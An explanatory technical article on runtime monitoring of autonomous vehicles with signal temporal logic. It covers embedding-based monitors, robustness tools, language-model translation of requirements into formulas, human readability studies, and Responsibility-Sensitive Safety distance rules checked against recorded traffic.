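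Embedding temporal logic, described in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), uses embeddings instead of lists of objects. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. To define a condition such as "the robot is not holding the object", an engineer supplies one or more reference images. The condition counts as true if the distance between the current embedding and the nearest reference embedding is at most ε, and its robustness is ε minus that distance.

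In one example, ε is 0.409, and the distance grows from 0.327 to 0.427 over four frames as the robot grasps the object. The requirement that the robot never hold the object therefore has a robustness of about −0.02 by the last frame. Unlike a margin in metres, this number has no physical meaning outside the network that produced it.

The choice of ε is critical, and Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to make it. One picks the value with the best F1 score on labelled recordings. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real occurrences that the monitor detects. The other method, which aims to miss few occurrences, finds the largest distance at which the condition was really true in each labelled recording and sorts these distances. With 99 recordings and a permitted error rate of 10%, ε is the 90th smallest distance. This gives at least a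 90% chance that ε is large enough for every occurrence in a new recording, if the new recording comes from the same distribution as the old ones. A driver or road unlike those in the labelled recordings would break this assumption.

The first test of the logic used 100 simulated trips of a simple vehicle that had to reach some places and avoid others. The monitors had F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.85 and detected every case in which the vehicle visited two places in the right order. For the requirement to reach a place, the more cautious choice of ε raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

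The monitor's average F1 on three simulated robot-arm tasks was 0.82, against 0.79 for the best competing method, but its F1 for sorting blocks was only 0.59. On real recordings of robot arms it scored 0.81, and it identified the order of the steps correctly in four of five recordings. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, scored 0.39, which is weak evidence of what current models could do.

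None of these tests involved road traffic. This logic also has no time intervals on its temporal operators, so it can express that a driver looks up before steering but not that the driver does so within four seconds.

### Three tools and an early prototype

Researchers often use one of three tools to compute robustness, and the same formula and recording can give different numbers in each.

| Tool | Margin of a predicate | Signal between samples | Other functions |
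|---|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo | Distance to the nearest values at which the predicate changes | Fixed time steps | Searches simulations for violations |
| Breach | Value of the function f | Straight lines | Online monitors, sensitivity analysis, searches for violations |
| RTAMT | Value of the function f | Samples only, or last value held | Online monitors, output robustness, input vacuity |

Because of these differences, a paper that reports robustness values has to name the tool and its settings.

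In the 2013 tests by Donzé and colleagues, Breach took 0.02 seconds to compute F[1,2] on 100,000 samples, and S-TaLiRo took 16.6 seconds. For "until", Breach took 0.2 seconds and S-TaLiRo took 486. On 100 samples, S-TaLiRo was faster for F. Donzé develops Breach, and the comparison used a version of S-TaLiRo that is more than a decade old. RTAMT is fast enough for many live uses, since even its slowest configuration took about 0.5 milliseconds per sample on a desktop computer.

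An early attempt to bring such monitors into cars came from a Toyota research centre. In *Runtime Monitoring for Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, Watanabe, Kang and colleagues (2018) used Breach to monitor two driver-assistance functions, though only in a simulated car. When a stationary car is about to be hit from behind, the first function applies the brakes to stop the impact pushing the car into a junction, and releases them if the driver presses the accelerator to escape. The second reduces engine power when the driver suddenly presses the accelerator in a stationary car, on the assumption that this was a mistake.

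In the simulation, a car approached from behind and the driver in front pressed the accelerator to the floor. The second function treated this as a mistake and cut the requested engine power to 20% or less, so the car in front did not escape. Although the second function worked as designed, the braking function relied on a written assumption that the engine would follow the accelerator within a set time, and the monitor for this assumption reported a violation. When Watanabe and colleagues switched the second function off, the violation disappeared. Such conflicts are hard to foresee when a carmaker adds functions by software update years after selling the car. The monitors also revealed programming errors in the researchers' model of the braking function.

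The monitors increased the computing time for a 30-second scenario from 0.42 to 1.87 seconds, which is still much faster than real time. Watanabe and colleagues proposed running the monitor on a separate computer in the car and tested a messaging system that could connect it to the other components. With 200 senders and receivers, messages took an average of 0.5 seconds to arrive, as long as the driver's entire margin in the takeover recording. A monitor that checks deadlines in a real car therefore has to use the time when a sensor took each measurement, not the time when the message arrived.

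## Where formulas come from and how people get them wrong

A monitor computes the robustness of whatever formula it receives, so a mistake in the formula carries over into the verdict. Most formulas begin as English sentences that an engineer or a language model translates. Others come from programs that fit a formula to recorded data.

### One sentence, eight formulas

Someone translating the requirement "When warned, the driver must take over within three seconds" into a formula has to decide what starts the clock (the car's request or the chime), how much torque counts as taking over, and whether a response at exactly three seconds is in time. If it is, the operator is F[0,3]; otherwise it is F[0,3), which excludes the endpoint.

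Suppose that the car in the takeover recording issues its request at 2 seconds, as before, and the chime sounds at 3 seconds. Two options for each decision give eight formulas, with these verdicts on the nine recorded samples:

| Clock starts with | Response | Verdict with F[0,3] | Verdict with F[0,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | at least 0.1 N·m | met | met |
| Request | at least 2 N·m | violated | violated |
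| Chime | at least 0.1 N·m | met | met |
| Chime | at least 2 N·m | met | violated |

The same driver passes under five of the formulas and fails under three. Whether the bound is inclusive matters here only because, at one sample per second, the response can fall exactly on the deadline, which would be rare at 100 samples per second. The other two decisions affect the verdict at any sampling rate.

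### Translation by language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write an STL formula from such a sentence in seconds. This requires the same decisions, but the user usually isn't told about them. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for this task and compared it with much larger commercial ones.

ReasonSTL starts from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters that can run on a company's own computers. The model reasons in writing and uses four simple tools for arithmetic, which convert durations and units, evaluate expressions and compute time differences. For example, the tools return 1,800 seconds for "within half an hour" and 3,048 metres for "10,000 ft". The model then writes the formula as a tree of operators and predicates.

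During training, the model makes eight attempts at each requirement, and a program scores them. A formula that fully matches the reference earns 1 point, and a partial match earns at most 0.3. Correct intermediate steps earn full credit if the final formula is right and half credit otherwise, but steps after the first faulty one earn nothing. This scoring discourages plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong formula.

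The test set, STL-Bench, comes from a collection of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, from six fields including autonomous driving. Ye and colleagues fixed each formula first, then had a language model write a matching requirement. A program scored the answers by comparing trees. It ignored the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", but otherwise required the same operators, signal names and numbers. For three of the systems, people also judged 100 answers per language by meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas.

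| System | English, tree match | English, human judges | Chinese, tree match | Chinese, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51 | 53 | 47 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31 | 50 | 27 | 51 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 26 | 53 | 27 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | – | 19 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17 | – | 19 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for the task | 7 | – | 9 | – |

ReasonSTL's large lead under tree matching disappears when people judge the meaning. With 100 answers per language, the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. So the training seems to have taught the small model the benchmark's notation as well as how to translate, though matching much larger models is still an achievement for its size. On about 200 requirements that people wrote without templates, the three systems scored 54%, 51% and 53%, in the order of the table. Newer models may do better, but a tool that gets about half its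 formulas wrong can only produce drafts, which is all Ye and colleagues recommend it for.

Some errors concern events. For "if the current surges past 75 amperes", the reference formula uses the plain condition current > 75, but GPT-5.4 wrote a condition that is true only at the moment the current crosses 75. Ye and colleagues analysed 75 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and found that 40% contained an invented temporal operator of this sort. About 35% contained a mistake in a number or unit, and about 35% involved an ambiguous signal name, such as "rotational_speed" where the reference has "rpm". Some answers belonged to more than one group.

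Models can also leave out an operator. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes an aerospace requirement that a navigation system eventually output one of four values after entering a certain mode. GPT-4o, an older model, omitted the "eventually", so its formula required the output immediately. The same omission in the takeover requirement would give G[0,4](request starts → torque ≥ 2), which a driver could satisfy only by already steering when the request started.

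ReasonSTL itself made a mistake that is easy to overlook. An antenna's pitch had to stay below 1.2 degrees for 120 seconds, and whenever it exceeded 0.8 it had to fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. The correct formula is

G[0,120](pitch < 1.2 ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15] pitch < 0.5)),

but the model closed a bracket too early:

G[0,120](pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15] pitch < 0.5).

The second formula checks the recovery only at time 0. If the pitch starts at 0.4, rises to 1 after 30 seconds and stays there, the trace meets the second formula but violates the first.

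### Scoring by form and scoring by behaviour

Neither score in the table comes from running the formulas on traces. A trace test would accept "rpm" and "rotational_speed" as the same signal if someone had linked the names, and it would accept any equivalent way of writing a formula. But it would detect the misplaced bracket only if a trace contained a late rise in pitch without a recovery, because the two antenna formulas would give the same result on all other traces.

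Comparing the formulas on all possible traces avoids this problem. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) does this for LTL, the logic without time limits. It counts a translation as correct only if the translation and the reference formula are satisfied by exactly the same traces. The program Spot can check this.

For STL, *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a more limited check that recognises reordered conditions and some logical rewritings. Even so, GPT-5.2 got 48% of the requirements wrong after seeing twenty examples.

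Part of the error comes from the tests. Wang and colleagues found that 114 instructions in their benchmark appeared with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator could get all of them right. In STL-Bench, one requirement keeps a robot's tool within a 5-centimetre radius of a target, but its reference formula allows only 5 millimetres in each direction. Tree matching can also be too lenient, because its tolerance for numbers is 0.1 whatever the unit. It would treat limits of 0.30 and 0.35 metres from the centre of a lane as equal.

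### Catching a bad translation

Some methods guarantee only that the formula is well formed. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replace free writing with multiple-choice questions such as "which symbol goes here?", so their LTL translator cannot produce an invalid formula. They note that a valid formula may still have the wrong meaning. The scenario generator in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* type-checks formulas drafted by a language model and returns any errors to the model for repair. But F[0,3] and F[0,4] are both valid, so checking the form cannot show which one the engineer meant.

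Only the person who wrote the requirement can settle what it means. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a method that translates each formula back into English and lets the user correct it. In one example, a blind had to stay closed for five minutes, but the model wrote F[0,300] blind closed. This was translated back as the blind being closed "at some point" in the next 300 seconds. The user objected, and the model changed F to G.

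This raised the accuracy of strong models on 500 requirements from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. Simply telling the models to try again helped much less. The smallest model improved only from 6.8% to 7.8% because it could not act on the corrections. The 89% is not comparable with ReasonSTL's 53% because the requirements were different.

Wang and colleagues allow the program to return no formula. It translates the requirement several times, checks whether the results agree, and compares an English restatement of the formula with the original requirement. With a 10% limit on wrong formulas, it accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. The limit is a share of all requests, including those that get no formula, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could still be wrong.

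### Learning a bound from examples

If nobody can justify a deadline, recorded drives may suggest one. Parametric STL leaves a threshold or time bound open, as in

G(request starts → F[0,d] torque ≥ 2),

and a program chooses d from data. Suppose four drivers who handled a takeover well reached 2 N·m after 1.8, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.5 seconds. The formula holds for all four if d is at least 3.5, but it also holds if d is 60. Good examples alone can never show that a bound is too loose, so the program has to look for the tightest bound that they all satisfy, which is 3.5 seconds.

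Maximising standard robustness would have the opposite effect. On the takeover recording, robustness after the request is 0.6 N·m for d = 4, 1.0 for d = 5 and 1.1 for d = 6, so maximising it would select the longest deadline allowed. A search for a tight bound must instead favour formulas that the examples only just satisfy.

TeLEx (Temporal Logic Extractor) learns formulas from good examples only. The user supplies the traces and a template with a permitted range for each open value, and TeLEx searches these ranges for values that make the formula fit the traces closely. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019) used TeLEx to replace a general ten-second limit with individual reaction times.

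A tight bound depends entirely on the slowest example. If one of the four drivers had been distracted and had taken 9 seconds, d would have been 9. A fifth driver from the same population has a one in five chance of being the slowest of the five, and so of violating the learned formula. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 examples. The learned value describes what these drivers did, but not whether they did it soon enough to be safe.

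Bad examples allow a better choice of formula. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes learning from traces labelled +1 for good and −1 for bad. A trace's label times its robustness is positive if the formula classifies the trace correctly, so the program looks for a formula that makes this product positive for as many traces as possible. If an expert labelled a fifth takeover of 5.2 seconds as too slow, any d from 3.5 up to but not including 5.2 would separate it from the good ones. The midpoint, 4.35, would leave a margin of 0.85 seconds on either side.

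When a formula has two values left to set, there may be no single tightest version. In the takeover recording, with linear interpolation between samples, the driver reached 1 N·m after about 2.6 seconds, 2 N·m after 3.5 seconds and 2.6 N·m after 4 seconds. Each of these pairs of threshold and deadline fits the drive exactly, and the data do not determine which one describes a proper takeover.

A learned formula also needs checking. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) used TeLEx to learn formulas from 20 paths around an obstacle in a corridor. One template divided the time into two parts, each with a box of permitted positions, and left the switching time open. The paper reports that none of the 20 paths satisfied the resulting formula. Running a monitor on the training data takes little time and would reveal such a failure.

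### How well people read formulas

Researchers often justify learning formulas instead of neural networks by saying that people can read the result. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable or made similar claims. None had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

One study tested how well 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, could judge STL specifications. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification that limited how a robot could move. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet it" or "invalid because some permitted plan loses". Each person judged 30 cases.

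The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would have averaged about 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The participants usually recognised valid specifications but usually missed the ones that permitted a loss. Missing them is the more dangerous mistake for a car, because it means approving a formula that allows a crash.

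Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred English specifications to formulas and decision trees, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge specifications better when they have to work through examples. In a similar game, 55 adults each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50%. Some participants had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one group, a monitor checked that each path met the specification.

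The average was 65%, excluding people who gave up. It was 62% for those who drew nothing, 66% for those who drew paths without feedback and 67% for those with the monitor, but the differences were not significant. Drawing roughly doubled the time taken. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to meet.

The task may have been unusually hard, since it required people to consider every permitted plan. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of LTL and found that its participants did better when they only had to decide whether a single trace satisfied a formula, though they too had more trouble with mismatches. Most participants in the STL experiments were also new to formal methods and had only one session to learn.

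These objections limit what the experiments show about trained engineers, but they do not restore support for the general claim. Readers can find and dispute the numbers in a formula, but approving a requirement for a car takes the different skill of foreseeing every drive the formula permits. Short formulas do not guarantee understanding either, because specification length had no significant effect in either experiment.

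Example traces may help people write correct formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents formulas that describe dangerous traffic situations. The researchers ran them through STL Debugger, a tool that generates signals to illustrate a formula. They found it useful even though they had a background in logic, but they did not measure its effect.

Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people traces that only just satisfy a formula. For the takeover requirement, in one such trace the driver would jerk the wheel just before the deadline and then let go. Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, to counter the habit of approving whatever they see. They also propose training people to look for violations, as auditors are trained to do.

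The success of Ye and Yin's restatements is compatible with the poor results for specifications in English, because Ye and Yin's users only compared a sentence with what they had meant. They could confirm that the formula expressed their requirement without noticing that the requirement itself permitted something dangerous.

### Requirements that cannot be met together

Two formulas can each be correct and still conflict. Suppose one team requires the driver to apply 2 N·m within four seconds of a request, and another, worried about abrupt steering, forbids torque that high for the first five seconds:

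G[0,4](request starts → F[0,4] torque ≥ 2)

G[0,4](request starts → G[0,5] torque < 2)

A consistency check looks for a signal that satisfies both requirements. Here it finds a drive without a request, which satisfies both vacuously. To expose the conflict, the engineer has to add the formula F[0,4] (request starts), because no signal satisfies all three formulas.

A common method gives every signal a separate variable at each time step and passes the resulting conditions to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether numerical conditions can hold together. For G[2,3] F[0,1] a ≥ 80, the conditions are

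(a₂ ≥ 80 or a₃ ≥ 80) and (a₃ ≥ 80 or a₄ ≥ 80).

The number of variables grows with the length of the intervals. At 100 steps per second, the four seconds allowed for a takeover require about 400 variables for the torque alone.

The tableau method of Melani and colleagues builds a tree of cases instead. Suppose the request starts at time 0. Under the second requirement, the torque must be below 2 N·m at that step. The first requirement creates two branches, one where the torque reaches 2 N·m now and one where it does so at a later step. The "now" branch contradicts the second requirement, so the program closes it and follows the other. The same happens at every step until four seconds have passed, when "later" is no longer possible and the last branch closes. The requirements conflict if every branch closes for every possible start of the request. If a branch stays open to the end, it gives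 an example signal that meets all the requirements.

Most of these steps repeat the same check. When the conditions stay the same over several steps, the program checks them once and skips to the next step where they change, so long intervals add much less work. The method assumes discrete time and requires every temporal operator to have a finite interval.

Melani and colleagues compared a prototype of the tableau with existing methods that use SMT solvers or first-order logic. The tableau was faster in many cases on tests that included published benchmarks and a realistic set of requirements from an industrial partner. It can also determine whether two formulas are equivalent by searching for a signal that satisfies one and violates the other. For the two antenna formulas, it would find a trace with a late rise in pitch without anyone having to record one. It would therefore be a better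 way to score translations than comparing trees.

When a check finds a conflict, someone still has to find its source. *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes a tool for translating and checking LTL requirements, distinguishes requirements that really contradict each other from contradictions introduced in translation. In the takeover example, the teams have to agree on a new limit if the requirements really conflict, but they only have to correct the formula if the five seconds came from a mistranslated "half a second".

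## Safe-distance rules checked on real traffic

Formulas can also come from the physics of braking. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for how much distance vehicles must keep from each other and what they must do when they get too close. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimates that showing statistically that a self-driving car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

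RSS instead turns the legal duty of care into conditions that a program can compute. The rules are meant to guarantee that a car following them will not cause an accident, though it could still be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop the others from hitting it.

### The braking story behind the distance

The first RSS rule is not to hit anyone from behind. A gap is safe if the cars would not touch in the following scenario. The front car, travelling at speed u, brakes at a rate B until it stops. The rear car, travelling at speed v, takes r seconds to react and in the worst case accelerates at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a gentler rate b until it stops.

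During the response time, the rear car travels vr + ½ar² and reaches a speed of v + ar. It needs another (v + ar)²/(2b) to stop, while the front car stops within u²/(2B). The safe distance is therefore

d = max(0, vr + ½ar² + (v + ar)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)).

This compares only the cars' final positions, which is enough if B is greater than b. The front car then loses speed faster than the rear car until it stops. The gap grows while the rear car is slower, but once the rear car is faster, it stays faster and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

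For two cars at 20 m/s, with a = 5.5, b = 4 and B = 10 m/s², the distances in metres are:

| | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car travels before braking | 10.7 | 51.0 |
| Rear car travels while braking | 64.7 | 120.1 |
| Front car travels while braking | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Safe distance | 55.4 | 151.1 |

Much of this comes from the assumption that the rear car accelerates from 20 to 31 m/s in two seconds while the car ahead brakes hard. If the rear car kept its speed, the safe distances would be 40 and 70 metres. The difference between the two braking rates accounts for another 30 metres, which the rear car would need even if it reacted instantly.

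While the gap is safe, the rear car may drive freely within its limits. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It must accelerate at no more than a during the response time, then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than B or drives backwards. This holds because a gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and at that moment the remaining distance is just enough for the response.

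Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that a safe-distance rule is useful for checking because it reduces a question about future collisions to a condition on current positions and speeds.

### The proper response in STL

An unsafe gap does not in itself break the rule, so a formula such as G(gap is safe) would be too strict. Hekmatnejad and colleagues instead use the moment when a safe gap becomes unsafe as the trigger:

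G((safe ∧ next ¬safe) → next P).

Here "safe" means that the gap is greater than d, and "next" refers to the next sample. P is the proper response:

P = safe R[0,r) (rear acceleration ≤ a ∧ front acceleration ≥ −B)
 ∧ safe R[r,∞) (rear acceleration ≤ −b ∧ front acceleration ≥ −B).

R is the "release" operator. In the version used here, φ₁ R[a,b] φ₂ means that φ₂ must hold at every moment in the window unless φ₁ has held by then. The duty to brake therefore ends once the gap is safe. Suppose the response time is 0.5 seconds and the gap becomes unsafe at 10 seconds. The driver must be braking by 10.5 seconds unless the gap is safe again by then, for example at 10.4 seconds. If the gap is safe again at 12 seconds, the driver may stop braking then.

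The rule needs the "release" operator so that it doesn't fail a driver who is still braking correctly when the recording stops. With "until", that driver would fail, because "brake until the gap is safe" also requires the gap to become safe at some point.

The full specification also covers sideways distance, since a car alongside in the next lane is very close lengthwise but usually no threat. A situation counts as dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, and the required response depends on which became unsafe last. The rear car must brake if it was the lengthwise distance, and both cars must stop moving towards each other if it was the sideways distance. Hekmatnejad and colleagues found many cases where both distances became unsafe in the same data sample, although in continuous time this would almost never happen at the same instant. The formula needs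 a separate clause for these cases, in which either response is enough.

### A pair of cars with a robustness of −7

Hekmatnejad and colleagues illustrate the rule with two of the 43 vehicles in a recording of motorway traffic, sampled ten times per second. Both cars averaged roughly 10 m/s. After 4.5 seconds, one of them changed lanes and ended up about 20 metres ahead of the other. At 10 m/s and with the parameters above, the safe distance is 21 metres, so the pair was close to the threshold and crossed it several times:

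| Time (s) | Gap | What the rule required of the rear car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | safe | nothing |
| 5.5 to 5.6 | unsafe | limited acceleration during the response time |
| 5.7 to 5.8 | safe | nothing |
| 5.9 to 6.3 | unsafe | limited acceleration during a new response time |
| from 6.4 | unsafe | braking at 4 m/s² or more |

The first dangerous episode ended before any braking was required. In the second, the rear car never braked hard enough. The monitor computed a robustness of −7.00 for the trace and identified the braking condition at 6.4 seconds as the source of this value. The condition required an acceleration of −4 m/s² or less, so a robustness of −7 means the car was accelerating at 3 m/s² when it should have been braking.

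The calculation evidently treated "safe" as a yes/no condition, like the request in the takeover example. The gap had only just become unsafe, so an ordinary margin in metres would have given a score close to zero and hidden the driver's acceleration.

The table also shows a weakness of the rule. Each time the gap becomes safe, even for a single sample, the driver gets a new response time. A driver who stays near the threshold can therefore postpone the duty to brake.

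### Results from 29 recordings

Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked 29 recorded highway scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds. Each check took an average of 21 milliseconds on a laptop, for trajectories averaging 6.8 seconds, which is fast enough to check such rules on large datasets.

Monitoring found 722 violations, or 5.9% of the monitored trajectories. These trajectories seem to be pairs of cars rather than single cars. The scenarios contained about 1,400 cars in total, an average of 48 each. Each car had an average of 8.8 neighbours to check, which makes about 12,250 pairs, and 722 is 5.9% of that. The share of drivers involved in at least one violation could therefore be much higher than 5.9%.

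The trigger also misses every pair that is already too close in the first sample, because their gap never changes from safe to unsafe. Adding a separate clause for these pairs found 780 more violations and raised the total to 12.3%. Because the recordings are so short, how a monitor treats the first sample strongly affects the result.

Of the 722 violations, 449 were sideways accelerations above the assumed limit of 3 m/s², which are unrelated to following distance. Another 194 were failures of the rear car to brake hard enough. Some of the sideways accelerations may be measurement errors. If a program calculates acceleration from positions recorded every 0.1 seconds, without smoothing, an error of 1.5 centimetres in a single position can change the result by 3 m/s².

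The 94% of pairs without a violation also include an unknown number that passed vacuously, because they never came too close. Hekmatnejad and colleagues did not separate these from pairs that responded properly, which makes the figure less informative.

The table gives the number of violations in one busy scenario for three response times and three sets of acceleration limits, in m/s². The limits on sideways acceleration and braking varied too.

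| Rear acceleration a | Rear braking b | Front braking B | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 6 | 5 | 20 | 33 | 435 |
| 5.5 | 4 | 10 | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| 8.25 | 2 | 15 | 261 | 583 | 902 |

With the original limits, raising the response time from 0.5 to 2 seconds increases violations from 204 to 606. A longer response time gives drivers more time before they have to brake, but it also lengthens the safe distance, so many more pairs count as dangerous. Most of the additional violations involved pairs that were already closer than the new safe distance at the first sample.

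The first row is not a valid version of RSS, because it assumes that the rear car brakes harder than the front car. The gap can then be smallest while both cars are still moving, a case the formula does not cover. For two cars at 20 m/s and a response time of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives a safe distance of 2.3 metres, but the gap would shrink by 3.1 metres before the rear car slowed to the front car's speed, so the cars would collide even though both had followed the rule. The other rows still give between 90 and 902 violations for the same traffic.

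### What a violation means

An RSS violation means that a driver would have had no guarantee of stopping in time if the car in front had braked as hard as the rule assumes. The car in front usually doesn't brake that hard, so hundreds of violations in ordinary traffic did not lead to hundreds of crashes. A driver who sees a clear road beyond the car in front may reasonably ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow. If that takes two seconds, the driver has broken the rule, which requires braking at 4 m/s² after half a second, enough to stop a car from 20 m/s in five seconds.

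*ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous test scenarios, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. It considers this desirable for guaranteeing safety on the road but counterproductive when searching for situations that are difficult yet physically solvable. For this search, it derives shorter distances from the physical limits.

The assumed parameters are a bigger problem than the caution. The CommonRoad data did not include vehicle types or road conditions, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose values that seemed reasonable for average passenger cars. Hasuo cites another set, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s this gives a safe distance of 34 metres instead of 55. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, from the documentation for an RSS software library, calls its values "only suggestions and open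 for discussion".

No choice of values is both practical and safe in every case. If B were unlimited, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that if automated cars had to allow for the best brakes on the road, they would always keep the distance needed behind a race car, which would hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. Weather widens the range of safe distances further. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that an icy hill and a flat dry road require such different distances that nobody would want to use a car set for the worst case.

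Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that regulators should set the parameters, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues reached the same view from their results. This would matter most for assigning blame. Hasuo explains that RSS can identify who is liable for a crash, namely whoever broke the rules, but that only works if the parameter values are fixed before the crash. Until regulators set them, the percentage of violations depends on the chosen parameters as much as on the drivers, and it is most useful for comparing drivers or systems under the same parameters.

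*Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (Arechiga, 2019) addresses the worry about excessive caution. It proposes contracts for a car's control software, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe as similar to RSS. If every road user follows the contracts, no collisions occur. Arechiga also gives preliminary evidence that they are no more restrictive than existing safe-driving guidelines for people. This comparison does not show how often people break the contracts, since many drivers ignore the guidelines too.

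One such guideline, the German *halber Tacho* ("half the speedometer"), recommends a distance in metres equal to half the speed in kilometres per hour, which is 36 metres at 72 km/h (20 m/s). With the parameters used by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, RSS requires about one and a half times that distance.

### Searching traffic for dangerous situations

The same distance can also help find dangerous situations without determining who should have responded. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses it to define danger in an international standard for testing automated vehicles. The standard lists 24 motorway scenarios, one for each combination of three types of road section, two behaviours of the ego vehicle (keeping or changing lane) and four behaviours of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or decelerating).

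Each formula has the structure

initially safe ∧ road section ∧ disturbance,

where "initially safe" requires 0.6 seconds without an RSS violation. A cut-in, for example, means that the other vehicle starts in a different lane, that danger eventually arises, and that the other vehicle is then in the ego vehicle's lane and ahead of it. Danger means that the distances ahead and to the side are both shorter than RSS allows. Rules of conduct mostly need "always", but these formulas mostly use "eventually" and "until", because they describe events to find.

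The researchers chose parameters that roughly reproduce the *halber Tacho*, a rule of thumb that German drivers learn: a response time of 0.6 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking rates of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. At 100 km/h, this gives 48 metres. They applied the formulas to highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, and found that cars were routinely too close, with 99,656 pairs breaking the rule at some point.

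Removing the pairs without a safe period before the danger left 32,398 traces. Many of the removed pairs were already too close when they came into the drone's view, the same problem that doubled the violation rate in the CommonRoad data.

The researchers could test seven of the 24 formulas, because highD shows no slip roads and their program handled only two cars at a time. A literal reading of the standard matched 74.2% of the traces. The standard defines acceleration and deceleration as differences in speed between the two vehicles, so it misses a car that is braking but still faster than the car behind it. When the researchers also counted actual acceleration and braking, the share rose to 93.5%. Including vehicles that partly overlap lengthwise, and those that cut in behind the ego vehicle, raised it to 96.1%. Requiring violations to last 0.6 seconds, rather than counting momentary ones,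 made little difference.

The paper also reports 100% precision, but this follows from the definitions. Every formula includes the condition that the researchers used to select the dangerous traces, so no formula can match a trace outside the selection. The 96.1% measures only how well the standard's categories cover the situations that are dangerous under RSS. Nobody independently judged whether these situations were dangerous.

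A comparison with earlier studies of highD shows how much depends on the definition:

| Measure of danger | Cut-ins found | Decelerations found |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 s to a collision at current speeds | 144 | 22 |
| Less than 2 s behind the vehicle ahead | 7,219 | 112 |
| None | 1,017 | 26,846 |
| RSS distance | 9,364 | 26,008 |

The studies also defined the manoeuvres differently. In the first two rows, only hard braking counts as deceleration, and the third limits how far apart the cars may be in a cut-in. The 9,364 cut-ins include vehicles that moved in behind the ego vehicle, and the literal version of the formula found only 4,091. But much of the difference between 144 and several thousand arises because RSS allows for the front car braking, whereas the time to a collision is long or infinite when two cars travel at similar speeds, however close they are.

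The formulas work well for yes-or-no detection, but their robustness can be misleading. "The other car is ahead, but by less than the safe distance" joins two conditions with "and", so its robustness is the smaller of two margins. Suppose the safe distance is 36 metres, measured from front bumper to front bumper. At 30 metres the robustness of "danger" is min(30, 6) = 6, and at 18 metres it is 18, but at 6 metres it is 6 again. A car about to be hit scores no higher than one barely too close. The researchers propose using the reciprocal of the distance, so that the score rises steadily as the cars get closer.

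### RSS in automated vehicles

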